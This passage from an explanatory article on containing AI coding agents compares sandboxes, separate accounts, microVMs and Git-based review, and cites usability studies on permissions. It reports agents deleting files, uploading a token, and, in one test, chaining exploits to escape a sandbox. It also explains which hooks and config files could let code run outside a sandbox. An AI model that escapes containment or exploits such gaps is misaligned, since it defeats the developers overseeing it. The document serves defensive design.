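Some of the files an agent can change run automatically. A Git hook runs when the developer commits, and a shell startup file runs when they open a terminal. Claude Code's sandbox makes many such files read-only, so that a command can't use them to run code outside the sandbox.

The sandbox protects Claude Code's settings, shell startup files, Git's hooks, and the folders where VS Code and JetBrains editors keep project settings. It also protects files that would make Git treat the project folder itself as a repository's internal storage, with its own hooks and configuration.

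To exempt any one of these paths, developers have to turn off all of the sandbox's file limits. The protection also makes commands such as `git merge` fail if they need to replace a protected file. The developer can run the command in another terminal, ideally after checking what it will change.

All of this applies only when the sandbox is on. Without it, Claude Code normally asks before writing to `.git` or `.claude`, but Anthropic says the mode that skips permission prompts also skips these prompts.

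When an agent has a separate account but shares the project, the developer has to protect these files by hand. Making a hook read-only isn't enough if the agent can write to the hook's directory. The developer would have to block the agent's access to `.git`, which would also stop it from committing. Bubblewrap can make individual files read-only inside a writable project, so it is worth combining with a separate account when people and agents work in the same folder.

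Protected paths don't cover the files that developers run on purpose, such as tests and build scripts. The agent has to be able to edit those, so somebody has to review them.

### A shared folder or review through Git

In a shared writable folder, the agent's changes take effect as soon as it saves them. The developer's test server, if it reloads changed files, may run the agent's code before anyone has looked at it. `git diff` omits changes to hooks, Git's configuration and ignored files. The ignored files often include installed packages, which contain a lot of code that the developer will run.

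When the developer and the agent have separate clones, as in sucoder's mirror, the developer receives the agent's work as commits. Git doesn't transfer hooks, local configuration or uncommitted files when it fetches a branch, so those stay in the agent's clone. The developer should review the branch from their own clone, because running Git inside the agent's clone may trigger programs that the agent has configured. For this reason, Git normally refuses to work in a repository that belongs to another user, and switching off that check removes the protection.

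Claude Code's cloud sessions also return work as a branch. Anthropic's diff view compares the raw contents of files, so a repository's display settings can't change what the reviewer sees. But the view can miss changes that commands made if Claude hasn't pushed them yet, so the reviewer should ask Claude for a final commit and push before reviewing the diff.

Tracekit Box never copies `.git` or files that look like credentials into the microVM. It is also stricter about what comes back. A separate program, the signer, checks each file in the agent's patch against a set of rules before Tracekit Box writes any of them. The developer must also explicitly approve some files, including development container settings and the workflow files that define what GitHub runs after a push. Workflow files deserve this extra attention because they can run on a company's servers with the company's credentials,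 and they aren't on Claude Code's list of protected paths.

The signer's approval means that a rule allowed the change, possibly without anyone reading the code. Ghosh says the signed record of each job similarly proves that nobody altered the record, but not that the work was correct or harmless. If writing a patch fails partway through, Tracekit Box reports which files it changed but can't undo the changes.

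An overlay file system is a compromise between a shared folder and separate clones. Anthropic describes how it can store the agent's changes in a separate layer, which the developer can inspect and then apply or discard. The agent sees a normal project, and the original stays untouched unless the developer applies the changes. The layer also includes ignored files and hooks, which Git doesn't track, so there may be much more to inspect.

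Review becomes less reliable as changes get longer, so it helps to delay running the code with the developer's full rights. The developer can run the agent's tests under the agent's account, where malicious code gets no access the agent didn't already have. Ghosh recommends a similar division for automated jobs on GitHub, in which one job runs the agent's code without any secrets and a separate job can change the repository but runs no code from it. On a laptop, the developer's account can likewise push the reviewed branch without running the project. This protection ends once developers run the program under their own accounts, as most will eventually want to do.

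## Do simple, legible defaults protect better than elaborate hardening?

Credential proxies, protected paths and signed patches all add components that somebody has to install, understand and maintain. A separate account is a weaker boundary than a microVM, but most developers already know roughly how accounts work. One argument for a separate account is that a simple boundary people understand and leave on prevents more harm than a stronger one they misconfigure or skip.

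### What "legible" and "default" mean

A boundary is legible if its user can predict what it will allow and then check the prediction. A developer who knows permission bits can predict that the agent's account can't read `/home/dev/client/.env`, then check by running `sudo -u agent cat /home/dev/client/.env`, which should print "Permission denied". Legibility depends more on the rules a user sees than on the amount of code behind them. A microVM relies on the 120,000 lines of KVM, but its user sees a simple rule, that the agent can change only one shared folder on the host.

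Codex's sandbox is on by default, whereas somebody has to create a separate account and remember to start the agent under it. By default, an agent running under that account usually can't change the developer's files, but it can use the network and read files that are open to all users.

A separate account is fairly legible but isn't a default. Codex's sandbox is a default, but it has a lot of machinery that its users never see, so evidence that defaults work doesn't always show that simplicity works.

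### Principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles in 1975. They drew these from experience, because nobody had a method for building a large system without security flaws. Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, reprints the passage for a university course. Three of the principles support the argument for legible defaults:

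- **Economy of mechanism.** Keep the design small and simple. A mistake that lets someone in by a forbidden route doesn't show up in normal use, because normal users don't try forbidden routes. Somebody has to find it by inspecting the design, which is practical only if the design is small.
- **Fail-safe defaults.** Refuse access unless a rule grants it. If a rule that grants access is missing, a legitimate user gets an error and somebody soon notices. If a rule that blocks access is missing, everything seems to work.
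- **Psychological acceptability.** Make protection so easy to use that people apply it "routinely and automatically". It should also match the way they picture their own goals, because people who have to translate those goals into a very different language make mistakes.

These principles don't all favor a separate account. Bubblewrap follows fail-safe defaults more closely than an account does when it starts from an empty file system, because the agent sees only what someone has added to it. An account adds little new code to a Unix system, but it relies on a very large kernel. Another of the eight principles is to share as little machinery as possible between users, and two accounts on one laptop share a kernel, `/tmp` and many background services.

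Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that their design principles "serve best as warnings". A design that violates one deserves careful review, but it isn't necessarily bad.

*A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) found that refusing access by default was still standard advice, but simplicity and psychological acceptability no longer played a central role. Smith blames the market for the loss of simplicity, because companies sell new versions by adding features, and each feature makes the product more complicated. Much free software follows the same cycle.

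### The argument in four premises

The case for a simple boundary such as a separate account rests on four claims:

1. A boundary protects only while it is on.
2. People turn on simple boundaries more often than elaborate ones, and set them up correctly more often.
3. Most of the harm comes from mistakes and crude attacks, which a simple boundary can stop.
4. Added machinery brings failures of its own.

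If all four are true, separate accounts could prevent more harm across all developers than microVMs do, even though a microVM is the stronger boundary on any one machine.

A boundary clearly has to be on to protect anything, but turning one on can also change how people behave. Many developers who write about using a separate account say they set it up so that they could switch off permission prompts. Their agents then run more commands without anyone checking them. If the account has a security gap, such as a readable home directory, these developers may be worse off than if they had kept the prompts. A boundary can also protect the wrong things, as Bernstein complained that qmail's did.

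### How many developers use a sandbox

The best available figures on how many people isolate their agents come from a survey that Prasakis ran before building SideKernel. It had 80 respondents, of whom 68 used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38.2%) were using some form of isolation, 7 (10.3%) had stopped, and 35 (51.5%) had never used any. The 35 could choose more than one reason:

| Reason for never using a sandbox | Respondents | Share |
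|---|---|---|
| Never considered it | 21 | 60.0% |
| Not aware of any good options | 11 | 31.4% |
| Security benefit doesn't seem worth the effort | 9 | 25.7% |
| The agent's built-in sandbox is sufficient | 7 | 20.0% |
| Looked into it, but it seemed too difficult | 4 | 11.4% |

In the survey, only four people had looked at sandboxes and found them too difficult. Most respondents had never thought about using one, and a simpler sandbox wouldn't help them unless it was on by default. The survey is therefore better evidence for defaults than for simplicity.

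Difficulty mattered more to people who had tried a sandbox. Among the 33 current and former users, eight had trouble with ports and networking, eight complained of having to set up their shell, tools and logins from scratch, and seven found it hard or slow to share files. Six of the seven former users said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. But nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties.

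A separate account would avoid some of this trouble. A test server that the agent starts uses the same `localhost` as the developer's browser, so the developer doesn't have to forward a port. But the agent still needs its own logins and often its own copies of tools, and sharing files between accounts is one of the harder parts of the setup.

Prasakis found respondents through professional contacts, a startup community in Zurich, and online groups at Georgia Tech. A third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity, so Prasakis expects the real share of sandbox users to be considerably lower than 38.2%. But the figure may also leave out some people who were protected. Codex's sandbox is on by default and 26 respondents used Codex, yet the survey counted the seven people who relied on a built-in sandbox as never having used isolation. Counting them as sandbox users would raise the share to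 33 of 68, or 48.5%.

Prasakis also had a stake in the answers, having set out to build a sandbox that was easy to use. The survey's preset answers may have steered people toward certain complaints. The survey is reasonable evidence that many technical people run agents without adding a sandbox, but the exact percentage means little.

It also can't show whether people would adopt separate accounts more readily. Current users mostly named Docker Sandboxes, full virtual machines and a tool called nono. Separate accounts don't appear in the published list, which leaves out answers that only one person gave.

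### Windows users and their administrator accounts

Home users have long been able to use accounts with fewer rights, so their habits give some idea of how readily people adopt a simple boundary. Motiee observed and interviewed 45 users of Windows Vista and Windows 7 for *Towards supporting users in assessing the risk in privilege elevation*. All 45 used an administrator account, and 91% didn't know the benefits of an account with fewer rights or the risks of one with more rights.

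Motiee also studied User Account Control, which makes Windows ask for confirmation before a program gains administrator rights. In that study, 69% of participants either didn't use the prompts or responded to them incorrectly. The figure combines both groups, so it doesn't show how many people had turned the feature off.

None of the 45 participants used an account without administrator rights for everyday work, though it is one of the simplest boundaries available. They were ordinary computer users, and developers would probably know more about accounts. Windows makes the first account on a new computer an administrator, so most participants may just have kept the account they were given. Here, too, the default seems to have mattered more than how simple the alternative was.

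Developers also switch protections off, as many do with Claude Code's permission prompts. In one online discussion about a web server that refused access, the top-voted answer was to disable the server's access control completely.

### How often people get permissions wrong

That example comes from *Multiview*, in which Shen, Shan and Zhou built a tool for diagnosing refused access and tested it on 20 people. Eleven were working professionals, and nine were computer science graduate students who knew how to run Linux servers. Each tried to fix five problems based on real cases, two or three with the tool's report and the rest without it. They could search the web, and a security expert judged whether their changes were safe.

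Two of the problems involved Unix file permissions, and ten people attempted each one without the report. In the easier one, users couldn't download a shared file because they were in the wrong group, and none of the ten people made an unsafe change. In the other, a web server couldn't reach some pages because it lacked search permission on a directory further up the path, and five of the ten made an unsafe change. Three of those five had searched for the error message and copied forum commands that let every account on the machine pass through the directories.

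The remaining three problems involved the web server's own access rules. Without the report, between 40% and 70% of participants made an unsafe change, compared with an average of 25% for the two file permission problems. This somewhat supports the claim that people handle simpler rules better, although the comparison includes only two problems of one kind and three of the other. Over all five problems, the tool's report reduced unsafe changes from 44% to 2%.

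The same search permission is missing when the agent needs a repository inside the developer's home directory. The quick fix from a forum opens the home directory to every account, including any the developer later creates for other agents. An access control list entry can open it to the one agent alone.

*How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (Shen et al., 2017) found that 38.1% of the real cases it examined ended with a new security misconfiguration. Many came from trial and error, and the paper gives as one basic reason that error messages contain too little information. "Permission denied", for example, doesn't identify the directory that caused the refusal.

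These results complicate the argument for fail-safe defaults. Saltzer and Schroeder considered a mistaken refusal safe because somebody would notice it quickly. But the person who notices usually wants to get back to work and may grant far too much access to clear the error. Nobody complains about the extra access, so it tends to stay.

### Access control lists are harder still

In *Relating Declarative Semantics and Usability in Access Control*, Krishnan (2012) tested how well people understand access control lists. The participants were science and engineering students who used Linux regularly but didn't know the standard commands for these lists, `getfacl` and `setfacl`. After some training, 19 did five tasks with the standard commands. Another 19 did the same tasks with `askfacl`, a tool Krishnan designed to answer directly whether a user has access. The underlying rules were the same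 for both groups.

| | Standard commands | `askfacl` |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers over all five tasks | 68 of 95 | 87 of 95 |
| Average time for a correct answer | 2 min 33 s | 1 min 26 s |
| Correct answers when giving a file's owner write access | 4 of 19 | 17 of 19 |

In the task about the owner, a user called `harry` owned the file and also had a separate named entry in the list. The owner's entry takes precedence, so changing the named entry has no effect. In another task, participants had to let a group write to a file. This required changing the mask, which could also give write access to six other users and groups. When Krishnan counted such side effects as errors, accuracy with the standard commands dropped significantly.

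The participants also rated their confidence after each task. Krishnan found no significant link between how confident they were and whether they were right, so a developer who feels sure about a permission still has reason to test it.

The participants were beginners, and Krishnan compared a new tool with the one it was meant to improve on. Experienced administrators might do much better. But many developers who set up an agent's account will also be using access control lists for the first time.

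A separate account is easy to understand when the agent has its own home directory and its own clone of the project. It is much harder to understand when two accounts edit the same folder, because the developer has to think about groups, umasks, masks and inherited entries. Krishnan's results suggest that better tools could make shared folders somewhat easier to understand without changing the kernel's rules.

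### Whether most harm is crude

In the best-documented accidents with coding agents, the agents used access they already had. One agent had permission to delete the 48,000 files it deleted, and another could already read the engineer's GitHub token that it uploaded. A separate account without access to those files would have stopped both.

No one has measured how much harm agents cause in total, or how much of it comes from accidents. Published cases are a biased sample, because a developer notices within minutes that a project has disappeared but may never learn that a package copied a cloud key. Crude failures may therefore make up most known incidents without causing most of the damage.

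Agents are also getting better at finding ways around obstacles. Prasakis cites OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in, in which an agent found and exploited a chain of vulnerabilities, escaped its sandbox and local networks, and reached the internet. This happened during a test of the model, so it is weak evidence of how agents behave during ordinary coding, but it shows that some agents can carry out an attack that once required a skilled person. Making the boundary easy for the developer to understand doesn't help much against such an agent.

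### When added machinery fails

Several features meant to limit access have introduced weaknesses of their own, including snapd's private `/tmp`, sudo's chroot option and Tracekit Box's credential proxy. If a sandbox fails to start and lets commands run anyway, users may wrongly believe those commands are restricted.

Extra mechanisms don't always make a system less safe. Smith's own list of principles includes defense in depth, or building independent layers, such as a sandbox under a separate account, so that an attacker has to defeat more than one. An extra layer is most dangerous when it runs with root privileges or when people drop another protection because they trust the new one.

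A simple mechanism can also grant access too broadly. Codex's developers considered using Windows' integrity levels, which prevent a process with a low level from writing to anything with a higher one. Running Codex at the low level and marking the project as low too would have needed no administrator rights. Wiesen says the idea "looked elegant on paper", but it would have let every low-level process on the machine write to the project, including ones unrelated to Codex. The team chose a more complicated design that gave access only to its own sandbox.

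### An invented calculation

Suppose a simple boundary is on in 90% of sessions and stops 90% of the harmful actions in those sessions. If harmful actions are spread evenly over all sessions, it prevents 0.90 × 0.90, or 81%, of them. A stronger boundary that stops 99% but is on in only 38.2% of sessions prevents 0.99 × 0.382, or about 38%. These inputs are invented except the 38.2%, which comes from Prasakis's survey and is a share of people rather than sessions.

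The simple boundary wins only because of the assumption that people use it far more often. To match it, the stronger one would have to be on in about 82% of sessions, which a vendor could achieve by making it the default. Other invented assumptions change the result too:

| Assumption | Simple boundary prevents | Stronger boundary prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions are spread evenly over all sessions | 81% of harmful actions | 38% of harmful actions |
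| Each boundary is on in only 38.2% of sessions | 34% of harmful actions | 38% of harmful actions |
| Half of harmful actions happen while the simple boundary is off, and 70% happen while the stronger one is on | 45% of harmful actions | 69% of harmful actions |
| One loss in 1,000 costs 10,000 hours, and only the stronger boundary can stop it | 7% of lost hours | 38% of lost hours |

The third row covers cases where use of a boundary is linked to risk. Developers may switch off the simple boundary for the jobs most likely to go wrong, such as a large system upgrade. People who set up a microVM may do so because they run agents unattended or work with code they don't trust.

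The last row assumes that the other 999 losses are one hour each, for a total of 10,999 hours. The simple boundary prevents 81% of the small losses, saving about 809 hours. The stronger one saves about 4,160 hours, even though it prevents fewer than half as many incidents. But a rare disaster doesn't always require a sophisticated escape. If the worst loss would be an agent wiping a production database with a key it found in the developer's home directory, a separate account might prevent that too.

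Repeated attempts also raise an agent's chance of getting through. If it makes 20 independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88%. With a 1% chance per attempt, it is about 18%. In practice, the attempts may all depend on the same flaw, in which case further tries add little. But thousands of machines with the same setup may share that flaw, and a single working method would get through on all of them.

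Nobody knows the real percentages, and they would be hard to measure. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed comparing the effort needed to defeat a protection with an attacker's resources, as people do with safes. They doubted this worked well for computers, because an attacker often gets in by finding a mistake in the design or code, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take.

### Complex sandboxes with simple rules

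The strongest challenge to the argument for simple boundaries is that a vendor can use complicated machinery to enforce a simple rule and turn it on for everyone. Codex's default lets commands read almost anything, write only in the workspace, and use no network. A developer can remember that rule without knowing anything about restricted tokens or firewall rules. Unlike a separate account, a sandbox that is on by default also protects people like the 21 in Prasakis's survey who had never considered sandboxing, as long as their agent comes with one.

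Wiesen acknowledges that Codex's Windows sandbox isn't particularly simple, but says that "each piece of complexity was added out of necessity". Windows users might have gone back to giving Codex full access if a simpler design had blocked too much work.

However, which parts of the setup are necessary depends on the goal. Someone who wants to hide credentials could skip the step that opens the developer's profile folder to the sandbox accounts, although some tools would then fail. The extra accounts are harder to remove because the firewall rules depend on them.

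A developer who doesn't know that a sandbox is running may spend an hour wondering why a build fails or why the agent seems to be root. The quickest fix is often to turn the sandbox off, much as the administrators in the permission studies opened up whole directories. A vendor's mistake can also affect all of its users at once, although the vendor can then fix it for everyone with one update.

Vendors can reduce this risk by showing which rule blocked an action and what a proposed exception would allow. In a second study by Motiee, 48 people judged what information a Windows prompt should contain. The most understandable and useful items included the program's name, where it came from and what it would change. Motiee recommended showing only the items that matter in each situation, so people don't get used to clicking through prompts. A coding agent could name the file or site that its sandbox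 blocked and offer to allow only that one.
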